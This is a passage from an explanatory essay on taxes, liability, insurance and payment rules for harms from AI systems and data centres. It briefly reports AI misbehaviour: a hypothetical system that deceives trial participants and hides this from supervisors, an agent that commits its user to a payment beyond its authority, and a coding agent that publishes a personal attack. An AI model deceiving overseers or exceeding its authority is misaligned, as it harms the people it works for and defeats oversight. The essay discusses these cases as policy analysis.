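Farhi and Gabaix used an online experiment by Taubinsky and Rees-Jones to estimate how much shoppers' inattention to a tax should change its size. The experiment studied sales taxes that American shops leave off the price tag. Shoppers took account of a quarter of the tax on average, but this share varied widely between them. If every shopper had taken account of exactly a quarter, the right tax would be four times the harm. With the variation in the experiment, it is 1.3 times the harm.

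A limit on quantity avoids pass-through, since a mill with a permit for 4 tonnes can't produce 5, however it calculates bonuses. Its weakness is treating every mill alike. Farhi and Gabaix find that a uniform limit beats a tax when payers' best quantities are similar and their attention to the tax varies a lot. When attention varies, greater harm also favours the limit, because payers' errors do more damage.

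In the table, every mill's best output is 4 tonnes, so a limit of 4 tonnes would be perfect. If the best output were 3 tonnes at half the mills and 5 at the other half, regardless of their pass-through, a limit of 4 would cost an average of 1 per mill, while the tax of 4.8 would still cost only 0.40.

These formulas describe consumers, and applying them to organisations is an analogy. A shopper's m depends on attention, a company's on who pays the bill and how managers' bonuses are calculated, and an AI system's on whether its developers included the charge in its objective. A regulator could estimate a company's m by comparing how it responds to the tax and to an equal rise in a cost its managers already track. The estimate would go out of date whenever the company changed its accounts.

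### Harm that nobody has measured yet

Carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whoever emits it. But the harm from a new AI system may be unknown when its developer has to decide whether to release it, and the developer and the regulator may disagree about how harmful it will be. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask which policies still work under these conditions.

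The model has two periods and one developer. In the first period, the developer releases an AI system either to everyone or to a limited group of users as a test. In the second, it releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. Each user benefits from the system but imposes a harm of unknown size on the whole population. A test may reveal more about that harm, and the chance that it does rises steeply at first as the number of test users grows. In one version of the formula, a test with 1% of the users needed to guarantee new information has a 10% chance of producing it, and a test with 25% of them has a 50% chance.

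Test users also harm outsiders, so the best test for society is just large enough to be informative. Without intervention, the developer releases too widely because it bears little or none of the harm. It is also at least as optimistic about the harm as society is.

#### Taxing the harm that occurs

Suppose each user gains 10 from the system, and the developer can charge 10 for it. Society expects each user to cause 12 in harm to others, so a full release would be a mistake. The government announces that the developer will pay for whatever harm occurs.

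If the developer also expects 12, it expects to lose 2 per user and does not release. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that, when beliefs agree, this tax leads the developer to the best decisions on both testing and release. The developer's expected profit then equals society's expected gain, apart from a constant that no decision can change.

If the developer expects harm of only 6 per user, it foresees a profit of 4 per user and releases the system to everyone. It may learn from the tax bill that it was wrong, but only after the harm has happened. Its optimism has the same effect as a pass-through of one half. Doubling the tax would correct this release decision, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer was. No multiple of the tax would deter a developer that is certain its system is harmless.

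#### Taxing the harm that the regulator expects

The government could instead charge 12 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. An optimistic developer would still have to count the full charge. If the developer suffers none of the harm, this charge corrects its decision about full release.

A tax on harm to others does not ensure that a test is the right size. Suppose the regulator thinks a test has a 30% chance of clearing the system for release, while the developer thinks the chance is 80%. The developer then sees more value in the test than society does, and enrols too many people. An extra charge on test users could correct this, but the right charge depends on the gap between the two estimates, and only the developer knows its own. If the regulator asks, the developer can lower the charge by understating its estimate.

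When the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs, it has to charge every type of developer the same rate per user. The best such rate suits the average developer, so some tests are too large and others too small. The same problem arose with the mixed mills, which differed in their bonus formulas rather than their beliefs.

#### Testing first, then approval

The policy that reaches the best outcome in the model limits the number of users directly. If the regulator expects little harm, it allows full release at once. Otherwise it limits the number of users in a test, looks at the results, and then either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. If nobody could undo a release, the regulator would just allow or forbid it at the start.

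To set the limit, the regulator needs only its own estimate of the harm. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants a test at least as large as the limit allows, and all of them run a test of the right size. The limit also works when a firm can't pay for all the harm it causes.

This result depends on several assumptions. "Best" means best according to the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that overestimates the danger would block useful systems, and that would count as success in the model. A developer more worried than the regulator might run too small a test, and a maximum test size wouldn't prevent that. Companies can also lobby the agency that approves their products, a risk that Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge but leave out of the model.

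The result also leaves room for other taxes, because it applies only to a tax with a single rate per user. A tax that confiscated all revenue from any release beyond the approved size would have the same effect as the limit. Guerreiro and colleagues also accept that a tax on actual harm works well if developers know more about the risks than regulators, the two sides mostly agree, and the authorities can enforce payment. They think the American reliance on lawsuits suits those conditions, while the European Union's bans and supervised tests of risky systems suit deeper disagreement.

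More than 50 financial regulators have adopted supervised testing since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced it in 2015. Some AI developers also limit releases voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations first, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example of the testing they analyse. When a test is voluntary, the developer chooses its size and decides what counts as a good result.

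#### When users also harm themselves

In the main version of the model, users know that the system may harm them, for instance by manipulating their choices, so they pay less for it. If using it is worth 10 before counting an expected 3 of harm to the user, the developer can charge only 7, which gives the developer a reason to care about that harm. An extension of the model adds internalities, which are harms to users that they don't take into account when deciding whether to use the system.

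In the extension, users overlook the harm to themselves and pay the full 10. The developer no longer loses revenue because of that harm, so it releases the system in even more cases where society would not. The developer may share in the harm to the general public, but it never suffers the harm to users. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that internalities, the harms users overlook to themselves, can therefore separate private and social interests even more than externalities do. Testing followed by approval still reaches the best outcome.

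### What could an AI tax charge for?

US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax that would require large AI companies to hand over stock to a public fund, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of the energy data centres use. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes taxes meant to discourage harm from those meant to share out gains or pay for regulators. A tax on profits can share out gains or pay for regulators, but it gives companies no more reason to avoid harmful products than harmless ones.

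A tax meant to discourage harm needs a measurable base that rises and falls with the harm. The table draws on that paper's survey.

| Harm | Possible tax base | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strain on electricity and water supplies | kilowatt-hours or gallons | the same amount does more harm in some places than in others |
| Lost jobs | purchases of AI services | the tax also falls on AI that helps workers |
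| Misinformation | no close measure | the harm is spread out and hard to trace |
| Loss of privacy, discrimination | no acceptable measure | a price may treat the violation as permissible |
| Catastrophe | unusually high profits of large developers | the tax is the same for careful and careless developers |

Electricity and water use are the easiest to tax because utilities already meter them, but it is hard to separate AI's use from that of other computing in the same building.

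The effect of a tax also depends on where it is collected. A tax on tokens (the units of text that AI services process and sell) would not cover the electricity used to train models. A tax on rented computing power would cover training, but large firms could avoid it by building their own data centres. A tax on electricity would cover both training and running models, though the data centre's operator would pay it and the AI developer would bear only the share that the operator passed on.

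A tax is poorly suited to catastrophic risk. A tax on actual harm would come too late, and there might be no survivors to collect it. A tax on expected harm requires a probability, and developers and regulators disagree about what it is. The case for testing and approval is therefore stronger for catastrophic risk than for electricity.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also discusses the objection that firms will pay the tax and carry on as before. For some harms, the tax is supposed to work that way, since even someone who owned both the mill and the river might discharge some waste.

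The objection that a tax lets companies buy permission to do harm is stronger when the rate is too low, or when no payment could make up for the harm. A company that paid a fee for each applicant it rejected because of race would weigh the fee against its savings. A society that thinks nobody should do this at any price needs to prohibit it. Tax revenue also doesn't automatically go to the people harmed, so they may see a company pay to hurt them while someone else receives the money.

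Another option is to cap the total quantity and let firms trade allowances, as Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose for AI computing in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. They object to a flat tax on data centres' electricity because it would penalise those running on clean energy and encourage companies to move elsewhere. Many existing trading schemes give firms free allowances in proportion to their output, based on a benchmark for efficient production. This discourages relocation, but it also gives growing firms more allowances, which could be a serious weakness for AI. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, but growing use of AI still pushed up total emissions.

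### Virginia's tax on data centre electricity

Some data centres already pay indirectly for part of their harm. For example, the European Union's carbon price covers power stations, so it can raise the cost of electricity from fossil fuels. Taxes on data centres themselves are newer. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) describes Virginia's tax as the first statewide American tax tied to data centres' electricity use.

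The tax runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028. According to National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the state refunds any revenue above $600 million a year in proportion to what each operator paid. Bornstein and Bedi mention a research proposal for a tax of 5.2 cents, nearly five times as much.

Researchers at Harvard estimated the emissions of large data centres between May 2024 and April 2025. WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026) reports that those in Virginia used 21.4 billion kilowatt-hours and caused about 7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions. At that ratio, the tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour equals roughly $34 per metric ton, a substantial price compared with the schemes in the meta-analysis.

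But the tax is on electricity, so an operator that switches from gas to solar power owes as much as before. Like the charge per tonne of paper, it rewards using less but not switching to something cleaner. The tax is also the same however strained the local grid is.

The ceiling weakens the incentive further. Once the state has collected $600 million in a year, extra electricity use no longer adds to the industry's total bill. A single operator would still pay more for using more, but its rate would fall as other operators used more. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the industry would reach the ceiling at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, two and a half times what the Harvard researchers counted. But the tax also covers smaller sites, demand has grown since that count, and the state forecasts that it will collect exactly $600 million in the first year.

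Whether the tax is passed on to the AI company running the servers depends on the lease. For electricity from a utility, the tax falls on whoever is responsible for the utility account, which may be the building's owner or a tenant. If the owner pays the tax and charges a fixed rent, the company has no new reason to save power until the rent changes.

Virginia also kept an incentive that lowers data centres' costs by much more than the electricity tax raises them. Data centres that meet certain conditions pay no sales tax on servers and software, an exemption that costs the state about $1.9 billion a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). The net cost is smaller, because each dollar given up brought back about 48 cents in other revenue, according to a state review cited in Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center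 Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*.

Scott (2026) reports in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* that the state expected about $100 million from the tax for July and August but received about $26 million. Officials blamed older payment systems at some utilities. By the end of October the total had reached $91.4 million, according to Schmidt (2026) in *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*. These figures cover only what operators paid, so they don't show whether operators used less electricity.

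Virginia is still setting up the measurements it would need to tax data centres' water use. From January 2027, utilities must report how much water they supply to data centres each month, according to National Law Review's *2026 Virginia Environmental Legislative Update for Data Centers*. The state will also identify areas where cooling threatens the water supply, and data centres there will have until July 2032 to show that they have minimised their water use. This is a technical requirement rather than a tax, but unlike the electricity tax, it takes account of location.

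The electricity tax is to fund education and health care, according to WVTF's *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (2026), so residents beside a data centre have no special claim on the money. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that the revenue, which helps to reduce insurance costs for 200,000 Virginians, could give the state a stake in seeing more data centres built. If the tax cut electricity use well below the ceiling, the state would have to find that money elsewhere.

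## Liability for harm to others

A firm owes a tax on waste whether or not anyone complains. Under liability, someone who has been harmed must sue, and the firm pays damages if it loses in court. The prospect of paying damages still gives the firm a reason to prevent accidents.

Suppose the first paper mill stores waste in ponds beside the river. A burst pond would cost the town $10 million. The mill can inspect its ponds and build a second wall around each one.

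| Precautions at each pond | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of a burst | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Inspections | $100,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Inspections and a second wall | $250,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $350,000 |

Expected harm is the chance of a burst times the loss. Inspections without the wall have the lowest total, so they are best for the mill and the town together.

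### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, the mill pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of harm times the loss.

For the ponds, the court would compare the cost of each precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Inspections cost $100,000 and prevent $300,000 of expected harm, so a mill that skips them is negligent. The wall costs a further $150,000 and prevents only another $100,000, so the mill can leave it out. A mill that inspects spends $100,000 and owes nothing if a pond bursts anyway, while a mill that skips inspections would expect to pay $500,000 in damages.

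Under strict liability, the mill pays for every burst, however careful it was. Its costs are then the totals in the last column, and it again chooses inspections. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that both rules lead to the right level of care if courts set the negligence standard correctly. A negligence rule requires courts to work out the best precautions and find out what the firm did, while strict liability requires them to establish only the harm and its cause. If courts make mistakes about negligence, some firms will take too much care, to avoid being wrongly found negligent.

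The mill may build more ponds under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose another pond would earn the mill $200,000 a year before inspections and accidents. Under negligence, the mill pays $100,000 for inspections, keeps the other $100,000 and builds the pond. But the town faces an extra expected loss of $200,000, so the mill and town together are $100,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the mill would pay for that loss, so it would not build.

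Courts could in principle ask whether the mill needed another pond, but they rarely have the information to judge how much of an activity is too much. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, yet few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing it.

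Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples.

Strict liability also has drawbacks. Victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves, so courts usually don't hold a firm liable if the victim was careless. Strict liability also makes a firm pay for harm to outsiders without paying it for benefits to them. For example, an AI model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer liable for every attack might withhold a model that would prevent more attacks than it caused. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits while still charging for the harm.

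They also disagree about whether releasing an AI system can itself be negligent. By Ramakrishnan's account, Weil thinks a negligence claim fails when a model does something that nobody knew how to predict or prevent, because no reasonable precaution was missing. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can be careless. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions.

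If courts accept this view, negligence law could keep the most dangerous models off the market. But it would do little to limit how widely a developer sells a model that is reasonably safe but sometimes causes harm.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules.

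| Consideration | Liability is better when | Regulation is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | firms understand the risk better than officials do | officials understand it better |
| Ability to pay | the firm could pay for the harm | the harm could exceed the firm's assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | victims know who harmed them | the harm is hard to trace or thinly spread |
| Running costs | accidents are rare, so few cases reach court | lawsuits would cost more than routine checks |

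Liability is expensive to administer. Shavell's later survey cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

Courts can partly make up for a low chance of a lawsuit by raising damages. If only one harmful accident in four leads to a payment, damages of four times the harm give the firm the right incentive. This is the same correction as dividing a tax by its pass-through. It works only if the firm can pay the larger sum.

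Shavell thought it broadly made sense that liability mainly governed ordinary accidents while regulation covered serious hazards to health and the environment. AI has features of both kinds of risk. Developers usually know more about their systems than officials do, which favours liability. But the worst harms could exceed any company's assets, and some victims will never know whom to sue. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI may not discover that AI was involved.

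*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) also gives a mixed answer. In the model, regulators know too little about the risks, and firms sometimes escape a lawsuit or can't pay. Either liability or regulation may be better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one.

### When the firm cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and spending $100 million on precautions would prevent it. The expected harm is $500 million, so the precautions are worth taking. But the firm can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million, and it saves an expected $90 million by not taking them.

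The pass-through here is 2%, and a court can't raise it by awarding higher damages, because the firm already loses all its assets. Only a firm with more than $10 billion in assets would have a financial reason to take this precaution.

A tax on expected harm would avoid the difficulty. The firm could afford a charge of $500 million, and it would spend $100 million on care to escape it. But the tax authority would have to estimate the 1% chance before anything had gone wrong.

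Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives firms near bankruptcy a better incentive than strict liability. One of his examples has a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion, and three safety programmes. The last two columns, in millions of dollars, are calculated from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
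|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. If courts instead use negligence and accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can pay 50 for that programme and owe nothing after a catastrophe. This is cheaper than the 60 it expects to lose with the basic programme, so it moves from the basic programme to the advanced one.

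Ramakrishnan thinks the developer would have an incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme as well, but with these numbers the incentive is too weak. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would save money by sticking to the basic one and risking bankruptcy. A negligence rule helps here only if courts require less care than society needs. It doesn't help at all for the $1 billion firm, because spending $100 million on care would save the firm only $10 million in expected losses.

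### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then harms 100 participants, with a loss of $100,000 each.

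Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. But a system that would deceive its supervisors might have done far more harm. Suppose the jury decides that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the general formula for one victim's share:

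S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer could expect to cause. EP measures how much precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries. If EP and EA are equal, the trial participant's share is $2 billion × ($100,000/$10 million), or $20 million.

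The award in the example works as a deterrent only if the developer could expect the full $10 million of ordinary harm. If the accident had only a 10% chance of happening, CT would be $1 million, and the formula would give each participant $200 million, or $20 billion in total. The award has to be ten times as large because, nine times in ten, there would be no accident and so no lawsuit.

Awards that large bring back the problem of firms that can't pay. Suppose the $100 million of care in the earlier example would prevent near misses as well as the catastrophe. Even if a near miss cost the firm its entire $1 billion, the care would pay for itself only if the chance of a near miss were above 9%. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are unlikely.

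#### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy. Developers would pay for the risk in advance through premiums based on the insurer's estimate of it, even if their own estimate was too optimistic.

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said the largest available insurance policies were around $10 billion. For the firm worth $1 billion, a $10 billion policy priced at its expected payout would cost $100 million if the firm took no care. The firm would also still risk its own assets, so the precaution would be barely worth buying. Most of the $50 billion loss would remain uninsured, though, and a slightly more expensive precaution would not be worth buying.

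This also assumes that the insurer can see how careful the firm is and adjust the price. Van der Merwe and colleagues point to doubts about how well insurers can do this, and add that they may refuse to cover catastrophes whose probability nobody knows. Weil's paper set the limit of insurable harm at $1 trillion, but he told AXRP that the real limit was an open question.

#### Objections to the proposal

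American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. They have also resisted awards that are many times larger than the ordinary damages, and in the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that legislation could do so sooner and more clearly.

Juries would also have to quantify the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil answers that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. Individual juries can be wrong as long as their estimates are not systematically too high or too low, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average.

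A more troubling objection is that the proposal uses near misses as a proxy for catastrophic risk, so a developer could remove the small failures that lead to lawsuits and leave the larger danger in place. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a potential Goodhart problem.

The last part of the formula, EP, is meant to address this problem. If halving one kind of injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2, and a victim with the same losses receives a fifth as much. The developer then gains most from preventing failures that share a cause with the catastrophe. This works only if someone can measure EP, and Weil has asked AI safety researchers to develop the methods.

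The scheme would miss some harms even if juries did their job well. Weil's examples include election interference and a case where one company openly publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, which leads another developer to rush out a dangerous system. No court would make the first company pay for the resulting harm. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) also points out that liability does little to help with public goods.

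### Does liability reduce accidents?

Some of the best evidence comes from American workplaces. Workers' compensation pays employees injured on the job without requiring proof that the employer was careless, so it resembles strict liability with limited damages. Employers pay for it through insurance premiums. More generous benefits could make workplaces safer by raising employers' costs, or more dangerous by making workers less cautious.

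Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal figures on deaths by occupation to estimate how fatality rates varied with workers' compensation benefits. The incentive for employers to improve safety appeared to outweigh any loss of caution among workers, and the estimates implied that fatality rates would rise by over 20% without the programme.

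That figure is for a country without workers' compensation, and the data included no such country. Differences between jobs or places could also explain part of the relationship. The result is still substantial and fits the theory.

Kniesner and Leeth reviewed the evidence on American workplace safety and found little sign that government inspections had reduced accidents. They gave more credit to lawsuits, workers' compensation, and research and public education. They also noted that employers paid an estimated $210 billion a year in extra wages for dangerous work, compared with $132 million in fines. Much of the pressure on employers therefore came from workers who could demand higher pay, which people harmed by a stranger's AI system cannot do.

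Lawsuits may also deter companies by harming their reputations. Ramakrishnan quotes a legal scholar's summary of several studies, which found that the bad publicity deterred companies more effectively than the damages.

We can't learn much about rare catastrophes from any of this, because workplace deaths happen often enough for insurers to estimate the risk and for employers to see whether a precaution works.

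### Who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

If a waste pond bursts, its owner is easy to identify. But an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out actions with little supervision, usually involves at least three parties: a developer who trains the model, a deployer who builds it into a product, and a user who gives it a task.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to find him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He had authorised it to contact people but not to commit him to such a payment. In another case, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Its operator had given it broad freedom and had not read the post.

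Negligence depends on what a party could foresee, and when an agent causes harm, each party has an excuse. The user did not choose the agent's steps, and the developer could not know which steps it would choose. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an agent's autonomy can shield the user, deployer and developer from liability at the same time. The problem gets worse when one agent creates others to do parts of the job.

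Some scholars answer that developers can foresee misbehaviour in general, even if they can't predict a particular incident. Yao agrees that this may establish a duty of care but notes that it doesn't settle who should pay or how much. He proposes that courts use the agent's log to find where the agent departed from its assigned task. If the user controlled each step, ordinary product law would apply. If the agent chose the means, the case would resemble one involving an independent contractor. If the agent changed its own goals without checking with anyone, more of the responsibility would fall on the developer.

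In most American states, a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the responsible parties, who can then seek contributions from the rest. Elsewhere each party pays only its own share. Either way, dividing the damages can weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose a developer could prevent $12 million of expected harm by adding a confirmation step that costs $6 million. If courts applied strict liability and split the damages equally among three parties, the developer would save only $4 million in expected damages and would not add the step. All three would gain from sharing the cost of the step, but they would need a contract to do it.

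### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest towards strict liability for AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, while the 1985 directive still applies to earlier products.

According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the new rules treat software as a product, even when a company supplies it as a cloud service, and treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by a later update or by the lack of a necessary safety update.

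A victim must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer, which matters for companies that adapt someone else's model.

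The directive doesn't impose strict liability for all harm, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer therefore doesn't pay for accidents involving a product that meets this standard, so it still has too little reason to limit how much of the product it sells. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company hacked by an AI agent, as Hugging Face was, would have to rely on other law.

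EU countries have been slow to write the directive into national law. By June 2026, only Hungary had adopted a law, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had still not published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline.

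The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive to deal with gaps in ordinary liability law. The European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Claims outside the product rules therefore depend mostly on national law. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products.

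The United States relies mainly on the tort law of the individual states, meaning the rules that let people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article describes federal and state regulation of AI development as weak. Several states have passed narrower measures:

- California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability simply because it acted autonomously.
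- California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act requires such developers to disclose how they guard against serious harm.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are regulation, but they can also affect lawsuits, because courts often treat breaking a safety law as strong evidence of negligence.

Early cases are mostly about whether developers took enough care. In one, the family of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, or whether developing one is dangerous enough for strict liability. Ramakrishnan expects the danger argument to weaken as powerful models become common,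 because courts consider whether an activity is unusual.

### Foresight and control

Damages deter only harms that a firm can foresee and that its decision-makers can control. Courts often refuse to hold a firm liable for an injury it could not have foreseen. Strict liability may make the firm pay anyway, but the payment can't change a decision made before anyone thought of the danger. The EU product liability directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can restrict it under strict conditions.

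A firm can also know about a danger and underestimate it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release a model may be those that most underestimate its risks. In that case, liability has the same weakness as a tax on harm that has already occurred. Liability could encourage firms to investigate risks, but Ramakrishnan argues that it can also discourage them, because victims' lawyers may use the findings in court.

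Liability also works less well when firms cannot control the people who work for them. In the simplest theory, no firm is ever negligent, because taking care is always cheaper than paying damages. Shavell gives firms' inability to control their employees as one reason courts still find negligence. Damages also don't change managers' decisions if the bonus formula leaves them out, as it did the charge on the second mill.

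A developer that knows about an AI agent's dangerous behaviour but can't train it out can still avoid paying damages by limiting or delaying the release. It will do so only if the people who decide on the release count those damages as a cost.

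## Payment rules and contracts between agents

A tax office or a court has to estimate harm as an outsider. When a few known parties affect one another, they can instead agree in advance on who pays whom, using rules that give each party a reason to reveal what it stands to gain or lose.

### Paying for the loss one causes

Suppose three AI agents, each working for a different company, want the same hour on a computing cluster. The hour is worth 10 to agent A, 7 to agent B and 4 to agent C. Only one of them can have it, so whichever agent gets it leaves the others worse off.

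Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, each agent reports what the hour is worth to it, and the highest report wins. Each agent then pays

(what the others would gain in its absence) − (what the others gain in its presence).

If A stayed away, B would get the hour and gain 7. With A there, B and C gain nothing. A therefore pays 7 and has a net gain of 3. B and C pay nothing, because A would win even if either were absent. If the cluster had two free hours and each agent wanted only one, A and B would both win. Each would pay 4, because if either were absent, C would get an hour and gain 4.

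The payment works like a tax equal to the harm, but no official has to measure the harm because the agents report the figures themselves. No agent gains by lying. A's report affects whether A wins but not what it pays, so if A claimed 20, the price would still be 7. If A claimed 6, it would lose an hour that it could have bought for 3 less than the hour was worth to it. If B claimed 11, it would win but pay 10 for something worth 7 to it.

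*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers a broad class of auctions and public-goods problems, but not every collective decision. In general, no reasonable rule for choosing among three or more options can prevent parties from ever gaining by lying, unless one party dictates the result. VCG avoids this problem by assuming that everyone can express gains and losses in money.

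Language models don't always follow the honest strategy either, and in the same paper, truthfulness varied from model to model. One possible remedy is to present the rule differently. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) has language models bid both in sealed auctions and against a "clock", where the price rises in steps and each bidder decides whether to stay in. With the clock, a bidder only has to compare the current price with its own value. In the example, C would leave at 4 and B at 7, so A would again win and pay 7.

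### Honest reports of a wrong objective

Now suppose the hour is worth only 6 to A's company. A's objective rewards it for the number of jobs it finishes, including useless ones, so A values the hour at 10 and reports 10. A wins the hour and pays 7, so its company loses 1. B's company, which would have gained 7 from the hour, doesn't get it.

A reported truthfully, since the hour was worth 10 by the measure it optimises. The VCG rule gives agents a reason to report V truthfully, but it can't make V match U. A somewhat higher price wouldn't help either, because A would buy the hour at any price below 10.

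The three companies together gain 6 from the hour when they could have gained 7, and the payment makes A's company bear that entire loss. Any VCG payment has this effect as long as the other parties report correctly. The company therefore has good reason to repair A's objective, but only if someone compares what A spends with what the computing time was worth. If A pays from a budget that nobody reviews, it can keep overbidding.

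An agent may not have one stable value to report. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG's guarantee can fail for language-model agents because their preferences change with the prompt. If A values the hour at 10 under one prompt and at 6 under another, its owner has to decide which value counts before anyone can judge whether its report is honest.

### What a bargain needs

Parties can also make their own rules by bargaining. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) points out that Coase's result needs well-defined property rights as well as costless bargaining. AI agents could make bargaining much cheaper because they can conduct thousands of negotiations at once.

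Low negotiation costs don't guarantee a deal, though. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives an example in which a seller's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, but the buyer's agent walks away after two, so they miss a deal that would benefit both sides.

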